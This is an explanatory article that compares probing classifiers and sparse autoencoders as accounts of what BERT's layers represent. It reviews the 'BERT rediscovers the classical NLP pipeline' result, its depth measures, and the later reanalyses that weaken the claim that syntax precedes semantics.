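# Sparse Autoencoders and the Probing of BERT: How Their Accounts of Layer Depth Compare

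## Two ways to ask what a layer represents

BERT is a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. It consists of a stack of 12 or 24 layers, depending on the version, and each layer takes one vector (a list of numbers) per word and produces a revised one. Nobody programmed any grammar into BERT, but Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that linguistic information appears in its layers in the order in which older text-processing software worked, with parts of speech early and coreference late. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a linguistic label from a layer's vectors. A newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits the same kind of vector into thousands of units without using any linguistic labels, which gives a second account of what a layer represents. The two accounts are hard to compare because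 the methods measure different things and researchers have mostly applied them to different kinds of model.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, according to the paper that introduced the model (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). The model looks up a starting vector for each token, with 768 numbers in the 12-layer version and 1,024 in the 24-layer version. At this stage, "bank" gets the same vector whether the sentence is about money or rivers, apart from a component that marks its position.

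The layers supply the context. Each has two parts. The attention part copies information into a token's vector from the vectors of other tokens, and the MLP (a small feed-forward network) then transforms each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their result to the vector that was already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly shortened, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

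$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

that is, the starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. (The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step. BERT rescales the running vector itself after each addition, so for BERT the plain sum is only an approximation.)

Elhage and colleagues point out that information one layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer deletes it. They saw hints that a few components delete information by writing the negative of what they read. So if a classifier can tell nouns from verbs at layer 15, the information it uses may have been added much earlier, perhaps at layer 2.

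### The classical pipeline on one sentence

Older language software processed a sentence such as "Maria sold the car because she needed cash" in stages, and each stage could use the results of earlier ones.

| Stage | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | *Maria*: proper noun; *sold*, *needed*: past-tense verbs; *the*: determiner; *car*, *cash*: nouns; *because*: conjunction; *she*: pronoun |
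| Parsing | *Maria* is the subject of *sold* (and similar relations for the other words) |
| Named entities | *Maria* is a person |
| Semantic roles | *Maria* is the one who sells; *the car* is the thing sold |
| Coreference | *she* refers to *Maria* |

A parser can hardly find the subject of "sold" without first identifying "sold" as a verb, and the software can resolve the pronoun more easily once it has labeled Maria, but not the car, as a person. Semantic roles are distinct from the grammatical relations that a parser finds. In "The car sold quickly", the car is the grammatical subject but is still the thing sold.

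### Probes

To build a probe, a researcher picks a property, such as part of speech, and finds a dataset in which people have labelled it. The researcher runs the sentences through the model, records the vectors at one layer, and trains a classifier to predict the labels from them. The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant, and picks the label with the highest score. The probe's result is the classifier's accuracy on sentences it was not trained on.

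BERT stays frozen while the probe is trained. Tenney and colleagues explain that if BERT were trained too, its internal representations could change to suit the task, and the probe would measure those changes. Their format, edge probing, also limits the classifier's input to the vectors of one or two spans of text, such as "she" and "Maria". The classifier has to label the span or the relation between the two, so anything it needs from the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors.

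In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks what that score should be compared with. There is no obvious answer, because the score depends on the classifier and the labelled data as well as on the model. Researchers have also disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. According to Belinkov, Pimentel and colleagues argued for the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the vectors contain about a property. Others prefer a linear probe, because a large classifier may learn to compute the property from other information in the vectors.

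For questions about depth, the argument for simple probes is stronger. Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so the token vectors at layer 10 together cannot contain more information about the sentence than those at layer 9. An unlimited probe with access to every token's vector would therefore do at least as well at the bottom of the model as at the top. With depth, a property can become easier for a simple classifier to extract, and an individual token's vector can come to contain more of the context. A rising probe score is evidence of these two changes.

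### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. Its motivation is the hypothesis, called superposition, that a model encodes more properties than its vectors have dimensions. If so, each number in a vector helps encode several unrelated properties and is hard to interpret on its own. The SAE instead learns a large set of directions, called a sparse dictionary, such that every vector is approximately a sum of a few of them.

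It is a network with one hidden layer. In the notation of Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, it takes a vector $x$ from one layer of the model and computes

$$z = \sigma(xW_{enc} + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

The first equation turns $x$ into a much longer vector $z$. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the entries to zero. The second equation rebuilds the original: every latent has its own row in $W_{dec}$, which is a direction in the model's vector space, and $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

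$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises activation, with $\lambda$ setting their relative weight. Without a further constraint, training could lower the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long, which would leave just as many latents active. Designers therefore usually fix every direction's length at one. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

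An SAE eight times as wide as the smaller BERT's 768-number vectors would have 6,144 latents. With $k$ set to 32, a common value, 32 of them would be active on any one token.

Training produces the latents as numbered columns, without names. To name one, a researcher (or, more often now, another language model) looks at the passages where it is most active and writes down what they have in common. Liu and Deng instead use the weights to compute which output words a latent makes more likely. One latent at layer 27 of Google's Gemma-2-9B model promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen", and another promotes "your" in several languages. Researchers tend to call both the unit and its meaning a "feature". Here, "latent" means the unit and "feature" means the property someone takes it to represent, because naming is a separate step that can go wrong even when training has not.

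### What "depth" measures in each case

In probing, a researcher chooses a property and trains a classifier to predict it at each layer, or from all layers up to that one. This gives one score per layer, and the scores form a curve. A claim that part of speech comes before coreference means that the part-of-speech curve rises at an earlier layer.

Each layer usually has its own sparse autoencoder dictionary, with thousands of latents. To say anything about depth, researchers have to sort these latents into kinds and count them, and the result can depend on the sorting rule. Liu and Deng counted a latent as "semantic" if it was tied to a tight cluster of related words. They applied this rule twice, to the words a latent promotes in the output and to the input words that activate it. The two versions gave opposite trends for the same latents in Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta. With the output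 version, the semantic share was near zero in the first layers and above 50% in the last. With the input version, it was very high at the start and almost zero after the first third of the model. In two Gemma-2 models, both versions gave a U-shaped curve.

The share of a layer's latents that relate to a property is also a poor guide to how well a probe can read that property. If only 2% of the latents relate to part of speech, a probe may still score close to perfect, because it needs only enough directions to separate the tags. The share also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the language model. In a larger dictionary, one property may split across several latents and be counted several times. Latents that never activate, which Barez and colleagues put at 10–50% in badly tuned dictionaries, add to the total and so lower the share.

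### Readable, separate, used

A probe tests whether someone can read a property from a layer's vectors. A sparse autoencoder gives evidence about whether the layer represents that property in separate units. These are different questions from whether the model uses the property at that layer, which requires an intervention to answer, such as changing the vectors and checking whether the output changes.

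A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. The stream may contain what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information, which earlier processing produced and no later layer uses. Belinkov reports an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models.

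Information that can be read from a layer may also have no single latent of its own. It may be spread over many latents, or a specialised latent may replace a general one in some cases. For example, a "proper noun" latent might not activate on "Maria" because a "female first name" latent activates instead. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore warn against treating an inactive latent as absent information in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

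The usual way to test whether a model uses what a layer represents is ablation. For a latent $i$ with activation $z_i$, the experimenter subtracts $z_i$ times its direction from the residual stream and lets the remaining layers run. Liu and Deng did this for 100 of their semantic latents per layer and compared each with a non-semantic latent of matched size. Ablating the semantic latent changed the score of its associated output word more in 88–100% of the pairs. This is good evidence that such latents affect the next word, but a latent for "freezer" words that makes "freezer" likelier is about the easiest case to test. A latent for grammatical subjects has no such obvious word to check. The counterpart for probes is amnesic probing, which deletes the direction that the probe relies on and measures how much worse the model performs.

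Ablations can mislead whether or not the output changes. If it stays the same, the model may have a second copy of the information. If it changes, the edit may have worked through a route that the model does not normally take. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe such a case from Makelov and colleagues, in which an intervention changed a model's answers through a pathway that had been dormant until the experimenters wrote to it. Separate checks measure how well either method scores on random labels or on untrained networks.

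### BERT and the models that most sparse autoencoders describe

The large public collections of sparse autoencoders, such as Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, cover decoder models, which also include GPT. BERT is an encoder, and encoders differ from decoders in two ways that matter for this comparison.

In BERT, attention runs in both directions, so every token's vector can take in words to its left and right. In a decoder, attention runs only leftwards. At each layer of a decoder, the vector for "Maria" at the start of the example sentence is the same whether the text continues "sold the car" or "was sold the car", because nothing from later words can reach it. The vector therefore can't contain her semantic role. A probe on that token could do no better than guess the role, and a sparse autoencoder could not find a latent for it. In a decoder, the information can first appear at the verb or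 after it, whereas in BERT it can be in the vector for "Maria" itself.

The training task differs as well. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a blank, and trained BERT to recover the originals. BERT also learned to judge whether one sentence really followed another. A decoder learns to predict the next token. The top layers of the two kinds of model end up with different functions, even though *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of filling in blanks, with everything to the right blanked out.

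Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, isolated this effect. They trained the same architecture on the same data with different tasks and estimated how much information a token's vector retained about the token's identity at each layer. In the next-word model, this information fell steadily from bottom to top as information about the coming word replaced it. In the fill-in-the-blank model, it fell and then recovered in the top two layers, where the model has to produce the token's identity again. Changing the task also made a much larger difference than changing only the random starting weights. The models were small by present standards, but the design is clean, and the result means that late layers play different roles in BERT and in Llama, regardless of the method used to analyze them.

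A probing result on BERT and a dictionary result on Llama therefore differ in method, direction of attention, training task, model size and training data. For a better comparison, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, released pairs of encoders and decoders ranging from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair share their data, layer count and training recipe, and differ only in attention and training task. Running both methods on both models in a pair would show how much of a disagreement comes from the method and how much from the model.

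## The 2019 experiment that found a pipeline in BERT

Two papers from 2019 produced the pipeline result. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues built a set of probing tasks and measured how much BERT and three other models improve on plain word vectors. Tenney, Das and Pavlick then used eight of those tasks to test where in BERT the information needed for each appears.

Earlier work gave some reason to expect different kinds of linguistic information to appear in order across BERT's layers. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) found local syntax in the lower layers of earlier language models and coreference in the upper ones. Tenney, Xia and colleagues found that probes did 1 to 3 points better on average using every layer of BERT or GPT than using only the starting vectors and the top layer. They concluded that the most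 relevant information was somewhere in the middle layers.

### Eight tasks in one format

Edge probing frames every task as choosing from a fixed list of labels for one or two spans of text. The examples and counts below are from Tenney, Xia and colleagues.

| Task | Span or spans | Correct label | Possible labels | Training items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | *brand* in "it is a global brand" | noun | 48 | 2.1 million |
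| Constituents | *is a global brand* in the same clause | verb phrase | 30 | 1.9 million |
| Dependencies | *Atmosphere* and *fun* in "Atmosphere is always fun" | subject | 49 | 204,000 |
| Entities | *Disney* | organisation | 18 | 128,000 |
| Semantic roles | *pushed* and *Mary* in "Mary pushed John" | the one who acts | 66 | 599,000 |
| Coreference | *Disney* and a later *it* | same thing | 2 | 248,000 |
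| Semantic proto-roles | *endorsed* and *It* in "It endorsed the White House strategy" | is aware; exists afterwards | 18 | 7,600 |
| Relations | *burst* and *pressure* in "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure" | effect and cause | 19 | 6,900 |

The first six tasks cover the five classical stages, with parsing split into constituents, which are phrases, and dependencies, which are grammatical relations between pairs of words. The last two are extra tests of meaning. Proto-roles break a semantic role down into properties, such as whether the one who pushes is aware of pushing. The relation classification task is to identify how two things in the sentence are connected in the world.

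Five of the tasks (part of speech, constituents, entities, semantic roles and coreference) use OntoNotes 5.0, a large corpus with several kinds of annotation on the same sentences. The dependency task uses the English Web Treebank, the proto-role task uses annotated sentences from the Penn Treebank, and the relation task uses SemEval 2010 Task 8, a competition dataset.

In every task, the dataset supplies the spans. A parser has to work out which verb "Maria" belongs to, whereas this probe is given both words and only classifies the relation between them. A high score on dependencies therefore shows that the type of relation can be read from BERT's vectors, but it doesn't show that they contain a full parse.

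The probe is small but nonlinear. It shrinks each token's vector to 256 numbers, using separate learned weights for the first and second span. It then averages the vectors within each span, with learned weights that let some tokens count more than others. Finally, it joins the two averages and passes them through a two-layer network, which gives each possible label its own probability. The score is F1, which combines the share of the probe's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds.

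Tenney, Das and Pavlick trained these probes on frozen copies of the 12-layer BERT-base and the 24-layer BERT-large. Both were the "uncased" versions, which convert all text to lower case first. This removes an easy clue to proper nouns, which matters for the two example sentences below.

### Mixing weights and the centre of gravity

BERT-large produces 25 vectors for each token: the starting vector, which counts as layer 0, and one from each of the 24 layers. The first measure of depth comes from a probe that can use all of them. For a task $\tau$, its input for token $i$ is a weighted sum,

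$$h_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)}\, h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s_\tau = \text{softmax}(a_\tau)$$

Here $a_\tau$ is a list of $L+1$ adjustable numbers, one per layer. The softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to one, and $\gamma_\tau$ scales the result. Training sets these numbers together with the rest of the probe. Each task has one set of weights, used for every token of every sentence.

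If the probe gives layer 14 a large weight, the vectors from layer 14 were useful for the task. The centre of gravity summarises all the weights as an average layer:

$$\bar{E}_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s_\tau^{(\ell)}$$

For example, if layers 0, 1 and 2 have weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the centre of gravity is 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.3.

An average can hide a lot. If all 25 weights are equal, the centre of gravity is exactly 12, the same as if the whole weight were on layer 12. So the authors also measured how far the weights are from equal, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

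$$K(s_\tau) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} \log\left((L+1)\, s_\tau^{(\ell)}\right)$$

This is zero when the weights are equal and grows as they concentrate on a few layers.

The residual stream carries forward what earlier layers added, so layer 14 can get a large weight for information that an earlier layer computed. The probe also can't subtract layer 13 from layer 14 to isolate what layer 14 added, because its weights can't be negative.

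### Cumulative probes and the expected layer

The second measure uses a series of probes. The first, $P^{(0)}$, gets only the starting vectors. The next gets layers 0 and 1, the one after that layers 0 to 2, and so on up to $P^{(L)}$, which gets everything. For BERT-large that makes 25 probes per task, each with its own mixing weights. The differential score of a layer is the improvement that comes with adding it:

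$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}\left(P_\tau^{(\ell)}\right) - \text{Score}\left(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)}\right)$$

The expected layer is the average layer number, with each layer weighted by its differential score:

$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{1 \times \Delta_\tau^{(1)} + 2 \times \Delta_\tau^{(2)} + \dots + L \times \Delta_\tau^{(L)}}{\Delta_\tau^{(1)} + \Delta_\tau^{(2)} + \dots + \Delta_\tau^{(L)}}$$

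In the denominator, all the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the score with all layers minus the score at layer 0. The formula therefore gives the average depth at which the total improvement occurred. *Derivational Probing* (2025) applies the same formula to syntactic structure.

The following scores are invented, for a model with four layers.

| Task (invented scores) | Layer 0 | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
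|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88 | 94 | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| Coreference | 76 | 78 | 82 | 88 | 90 |
| Relations | 60 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 80 |

For part of speech the differential scores are 6, 2, 1 and 0, which add up to 9. The expected layer is

$$\frac{1 \times 6 + 2 \times 2 + 3 \times 1 + 4 \times 0}{9} = \frac{13}{9} \approx 1.4$$

For coreference, the differential scores are 2, 4, 6 and 2, and the expected layer is 36/14, or about 2.6. Coreference improves later than part of speech, as the pipeline claim requires.

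The relations row shows a weakness of the measure. The expected layer for relations is 50/20 = 2.5, nearly the same as for coreference, although layers 2 and 3 added nothing and the whole gain came at the two ends. A score can also fall when the probe gets another layer, which makes that layer's differential score negative, even though more input should in principle never hurt. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* suggests that the extra layer sometimes brings distracting features and that the probe overfits to them.

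The formula also ignores everything the probe gets right at layer 0, where the vectors contain no context. The authors deliberately left those cases out as trivial. In the invented table, 88 of the 97 points for part of speech do not affect the result. An early expected layer for part of speech therefore describes only the minority of words whose tag depends on the sentence.

### The order in BERT-large

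The table gives the results for BERT-large. The F1 scores are from the test sets of Tenney, Xia and colleagues, and the two depth measures are from Tenney, Das and Pavlick.

| Task | F1 at layer 0 | F1 with all layers | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.1 | 96.9 | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Constituents | 69.0 | 87.0 | 3.8 | 13.1 |
| Dependencies | 80.2 | 95.4 | 5.7 | 13.8 |
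| Entities | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| Semantic roles | 76.5 | 92.3 | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Coreference | 75.7 | 91.4 | 9.5 | 15.8 |
| Proto-roles | 79.6 | 85.8 | 9.9 | 12.7 |
| Relations | 56.2 | 82.4 | 9.4 | 12.8 |

Leaving entities aside, the expected layer rises in the classical order: part of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, coreference. BERT-base, which has half as many layers, showed generally the same order, with each task at roughly the same relative depth. Jawahar and colleagues reached a similar view of BERT that year, finding surface information in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top.

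"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" reports that both measures show this progression, but the centre of gravity supports it only partly. Part of speech is lowest and coreference is highest, as the pipeline predicts, but everything from constituents to semantic roles lies within 0.7 of a layer, and dependencies come slightly after semantic roles. The evidence that syntax precedes semantic roles comes almost entirely from the expected layer, and even on that measure the gap between dependencies and roles is less than one layer out of 24.

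Entities are the odd case. The paper's summary places them between parsing and semantic roles, as in the classical pipeline. By expected layer, however, they come before dependencies, and the paper's more detailed account of the progression leaves them out. The paper's explanation is that many entities are settled at layer 1, with a long tail of harder cases after that, and that the mixing weights lean only weakly towards the upper layers.

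The position of entities is also less certain than it looks. The word alone gives an F1 of 91.8 and BERT adds only 4.7 points, so a small change in which layers produce that gain can shift the expected layer a lot. If half a point of the gain came at layer 20 instead of layer 1, the expected layer would rise by 0.5 × 19 / 4.7, or about two layers, which would put entities after dependencies. The same change would move coreference by only 0.6 of a layer. Half a point is also the upper limit that Tenney, Xia and colleagues gave for the sampling error on most of their scores, including the entity scores.

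### Concentrated syntax, spread-out semantics

The tasks also differ in how many layers they involve. For the syntactic tasks, the mixing weights and the gains were concentrated in relatively few layers. For relations and proto-roles, the mixing weights were close to equal, and the probes gradually got more of the harder examples right over nearly the whole depth of the model. This explains why those two tasks have late expected layers but low centres of gravity. Equal weights give a centre of gravity of 12, so values of 12.7 and 12.8 mostly reflect the spread of the weights and are weak evidence of where in the model the tasks are handled.

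"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" leaves open why information for semantic tasks is spread across the layers. BERT may have trouble representing the right abstraction for these tasks, or semantic information may be harder to localise in any model.

Semantic information may appear diffuse in BERT only because two of the semantic tasks have small datasets. Relations and proto-roles have about 7,000 training items each, against roughly 2 million for part of speech and constituents. Mixing weights normally start out equal, and a small dataset gives training less opportunity to change them. Coreference is consistent with this explanation. It is a semantic task with 248,000 training items, and its centre of gravity of 15.8 is only possible if its weights are clearly unequal. Training the part-of-speech probe on 7,000 items and looking at its weights would be a quick way to test the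 explanation.

### Early gains and late weights

The two measures differ on where in BERT-large most of this happens. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. For part of speech, the expected layer is 3.4 and the centre of gravity is 11.7.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick attributed the early gains to shortcuts. A probe can guess many examples correctly from shallow statistics long before the model has resolved the difficult ones. The earlier paper has good evidence that such shortcuts exist. Tenney, Xia and colleagues gave a probe plain word vectors plus a view of the two neighbouring words on each side. On average over the tasks, this closed 79% of the gap between single words and ELMo, a language model from before BERT. For relations, simply knowing which words occur in the sentence captured more than 70% of ELMo's advantage,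 since a word like "caused" nearly gives the answer away. A few layers of attention could easily supply this much context. In six of the eight tasks the largest gain of all came at layer 1, as Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) point out in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*

The expected layer therefore averages over many easy examples that the probe gets right near the bottom of the network and fewer hard ones that it gets right only at later layers, so its value depends on the proportion of each. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) showed in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* that a test set with more distant pairs of words can give the same task a later expected layer.

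The late mixing weights may have a simple explanation too. "BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" reports that the largest weights tended to fall on, or just after, the last layers that still improved the score. A probe with access to all layers may score better by giving more weight to a layer where the hard cases are resolved as well as the easy ones. On this reading, the expected layer measures where the information becomes available on average, and the centre of gravity is closer to where it is complete. Both numbers can be right, but a sentence such as "BERT does part-of-speech tagging at layer 3" reports only one of them.

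Both measures also combine several layers, so neither gives a score for a single layer. The nearest equivalent to a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer would be a probe trained on that layer alone.

### Toronto and China Today

The averages describe whole datasets, so Tenney, Das and Pavlick also looked at individual sentences. They used OntoNotes, which has labels for five of the tasks, and followed the predictions of the cumulative probes on BERT-base from layer 0 to layer 12. Most words were of little interest here, since 89% of the part-of-speech tags were already right at layer 0. They therefore used a rule of thumb to pick out ambiguous sentences, and discussed two in detail.

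The first example is from a report about baseball and begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". To smoke a team is to beat it badly, and "toronto" here is the team. The entity probe first labels "toronto" as a place, then changes to an organisation somewhere between layers 3 and 7. By layer 2 or 3, the semantic-role probe has already settled on labelling it as the thing acted on. The classical pipeline assigns entity labels before semantic roles, but here the role is readable first. The authors interpreted this as BERT revising the entity type after resolving the role.

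The second sentence begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview". China Today is a broadcaster, but without capital letters the name looks like a country followed by a date. The probes initially label "today" that way, as a common noun, a date, and an expression of time attached to the verb. The part-of-speech prediction changes to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity prediction from date to organisation in layers 4 to 5. From layers 6 to 9, the role probe begins to label "china today" as the one who did the blacking out.

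Both sentences show that the labels readable from BERT's vectors can become more accurate with depth. For three reasons, they are weaker evidence that higher-level information corrects lower-level decisions.

The first label may not result from BERT's processing. At layer 0 the vector for "toronto" contains no context, so a probe can do no better than predict the word's usual label in the training data, which is "place". The change at layers 3 to 7 could be the first time the vectors contain enough context to indicate the entity type. If so, BERT had no earlier decision to revise.

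The timing also doesn't show what caused the entity label to change. Words like "playoffs" and "hits" suggest a sports team even without semantic roles, so they could have changed the label directly. To tell which explanation is right, an experimenter would have to remove the role information from the early layers and check whether the label for "toronto" still changes to organisation.

Only the Toronto sentence goes against the classical order. The labels in the China Today sentence all change, but they do so in the classical order: part of speech, then entity, then role. That looks more like the usual pipeline occurring in slightly later layers. The paper says that BERT "often" departs from the usual order and gives more examples in an appendix. It does not count how many sentences behave this way, and that number can't be estimated from a selection of ambiguous sentences.

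### The conclusions to test

Tenney, Das and Pavlick described their work as exploratory. They had studied one encoder and said that others would have to find out whether the trends hold more generally. They also noted that all probing of this kind can miss patterns that are present, and that finding a pattern does not show how the model uses it. They recommended combining probes with studies of the model's behaviour.

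The result that people often repeat as "BERT rediscovers the pipeline" combines at least five claims, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

1. Part of speech comes first. It has the lowest value on both measures, though constituents follow only 0.4 of a layer later by expected layer.
2. Syntax comes before semantics. By expected layer, constituents and dependencies precede semantic roles, but the centre of gravity hardly separates them.
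3. Coreference comes last. This holds on both measures among the classical stages. Proto-roles have a slightly later expected layer.
4. Syntax is localised and semantics is diffuse. The evidence for diffuse semantics is mainly from relations and proto-roles, the two tasks with the least training data.
5. BERT revises individual decisions out of order, using higher-level information to correct lower-level labels. This rests on selected sentences, without a count or an intervention.

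## Re-examinations of the pipeline order in BERT

To retest the order that Tenney and colleagues reported, most researchers trained new probes or reanalysed the published numbers, while one group deleted properties from BERT's layers to see whether its predictions got worse. Their findings most weaken the claim that syntax comes before semantics. The claim that part of speech comes early is better supported, at least as a statement about where a probe first gains from context.

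### Ten tasks on whole sentences

Researchers often cite the pipeline result together with another from the same year. In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) trained separate classifiers on each of the 12 layers of BERT-base. Each classifier received one vector for the whole sentence, taken from the special token that BERT places at the start of every text, whereas edge probing supplies the vectors of the words in question. The ten tasks come from SentEval, a public collection of probing datasets.

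| Task | Group | Score at layer 1 | Best score (layer) | Score at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (3) | 69.5 |
| Which word the sentence contains | Surface | 24.9 | 69.8 (4) | 49.1 |
| Depth of the parse tree | Syntactic | 35.9 | 41.3 (6) | 34.7 |
| Top-level phrases | Syntactic | 63.6 | 84.1 (7) | 76.5 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped? | Syntactic | 50.3 | 87.0 (9) | 86.4 |
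| Tense | Semantic | 82.2 | 90.0 (9) | 89.5 |
| Subject singular or plural | Semantic | 77.6 | 88.1 (6) | 84.0 |
| Object singular or plural | Semantic | 76.7 | 82.2 (7) | 78.7 |
| A noun or verb replaced at random? | Semantic | 49.9 | 65.2 (12) | 65.2 |
| Two joined clauses swapped? | Semantic | 53.9 | 78.7 (9) | 74.9 |

Jawahar and colleagues based their order of surface, syntax and semantics on these scores. Scores on the surface tasks do peak early and then decline. By layer 12, BERT scores 21.4 points lower on the sentence length task than a copy with random weights, so training seems to replace this information with something else.

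Syntax and semantics are much harder to tell apart. The syntactic tasks peak at layers 6 to 9, and so do four of the five semantic tasks. The fifth, the task with the replaced word, peaks at the top. Some of the peaks are also nearly flat. Niu and colleagues note that the tense scores from layer 6 to layer 11 differ by at most 0.3 points, so classifying tense as a middle or a late property is nearly arbitrary. They also agree with a reviewer who doubted that tense and subject number are semantic properties.

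They measured the overlap with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two orderings agree on every pair of items and around 0 if they are unrelated. They ranked surface tasks 1, syntactic tasks 2 and semantic tasks 3, and compared these ranks with each task's best layer. For all ten tasks τ is 0.596, but without the two surface tasks it falls to 0.269. They also tried giving each task a different layer, choosing the assignment with the highest combined accuracy. In that case, removing the surface tasks lowers τ from 0.455 to 0.049. The SentEval scores therefore support a split between surface properties and the rest, but provide little independent confirmation that BERT handles syntax before semantics.

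Jawahar and colleagues ran two other experiments that used no linguistic labels in training. In one, they took 3,000 phrases of known type, such as noun phrases and verb phrases, plus 500 spans that were not phrases, and grouped their vectors with a clustering algorithm. The groups matched the phrase types best at layer 1 (0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1) and half as well at layer 12 (0.19). This fits the early expected layer for constituents in the edge-probing results, but fits less well with Jawahar and colleagues' own summary, which places syntax in the middle layers.

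In the other experiment, they tried to rebuild each layer's sentence vector from the vectors of the individual words, each combined with a code for the word's position. From layer 5 upwards, coding a word's position in the parse tree gave a lower error than coding its position in the sentence. In layers 1 to 4, plain word order did at least as well. The margins are small around layer 5, but a defender of the pipeline can use this result, because something like tree structure becomes a better description of BERT's vectors with depth. They found this without training a classifier on tree labels.

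### Correlations with the pipeline order

Niu and colleagues also reanalysed the figures of Tenney and colleagues. They ranked the eight edge-probing tasks in pipeline order and computed Pearson correlations between this ranking and the two measures of depth. The ranking correlates very strongly with the expected layer (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005), which averages the layers at which the score improves, but weakly with the centre of gravity (r = 0.319, p = 0.44), which averages the layers a probe relies on.

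The weak correlation is less damaging than it looks, because two tasks account for most of the weakness. Proto-roles and relations come last in the ranking, but they are not stages of the classical pipeline, and their nearly equal mixing weights keep their centres of gravity close to the middle layer. Without them, the correlation recomputed from the published figures is r ≈ 0.87. This higher value depends mostly on part of speech and coreference, the two ends of the order. The correlation for the four tasks in between is only about 0.42, but four points are too few for that figure to mean much.

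A different reading of the data fits nearly as well as the one based on the expected layer. Niu and colleagues found that the pipeline order correlates negatively with how unevenly each task's gains are distributed over the layers (r = −0.869, p = 0.005), so tasks later in the pipeline have more evenly spread gains. Since most tasks make their largest gains at the start, and all eight do so within the first four layers, spreading the gains more evenly raises their average layer. A task could therefore have a late expected layer without BERT resolving it at any particular late layer. Niu and colleagues conclude that the data are equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information more dispersed.

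Niu and colleagues' argument against the claim that syntax precedes semantics relies on the claim that syntax is localised and semantics diffuse, so a critic can't easily reject both claims. The doubt about the small datasets for relations and proto-roles therefore applies to their argument too. If those tasks are spread evenly partly because they had little training data, then part of the correlation of −0.869 is also an artefact of the small datasets.

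### Whether layer numbers can be averaged

Their more basic objection is that layer numbers are ordinal. Layer 10 comes after layer 5, but it is not necessarily twice as deep in any meaningful sense, and the step from layer 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 20 to 21. The expected layer multiplies each gain by its layer number, which assumes that the steps are equal. Niu and colleagues call this a statistical fallacy and compare the measure to torque, because a small gain at a high layer can affect the result as much as a large gain at a low one.

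Suppose one task makes half of its gain at layer 1 and half at layer 10, and another makes its whole gain at layer 5. Their expected layers are 5.5 and 5, so the first task seems to come later. But if the upper layers change the vectors less than the lower ones do, it might be reasonable to count layer 10 as 7 and leave layer 5 where it is. The first task's expected layer is then 4, which reverses the order.

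Rescaling the layers can't always change the order of two tasks. If one task has reached a larger share of its total gain than the other at every layer, it comes earlier on any scale that keeps the layers in order. A defender of the pipeline order could answer the objection about rescaling by plotting these cumulative shares and checking which pairs of curves cross. Part of speech and coreference are about six layers apart in BERT-large and are unlikely to swap places, but dependencies and semantic roles are less than one layer apart and could easily do so.

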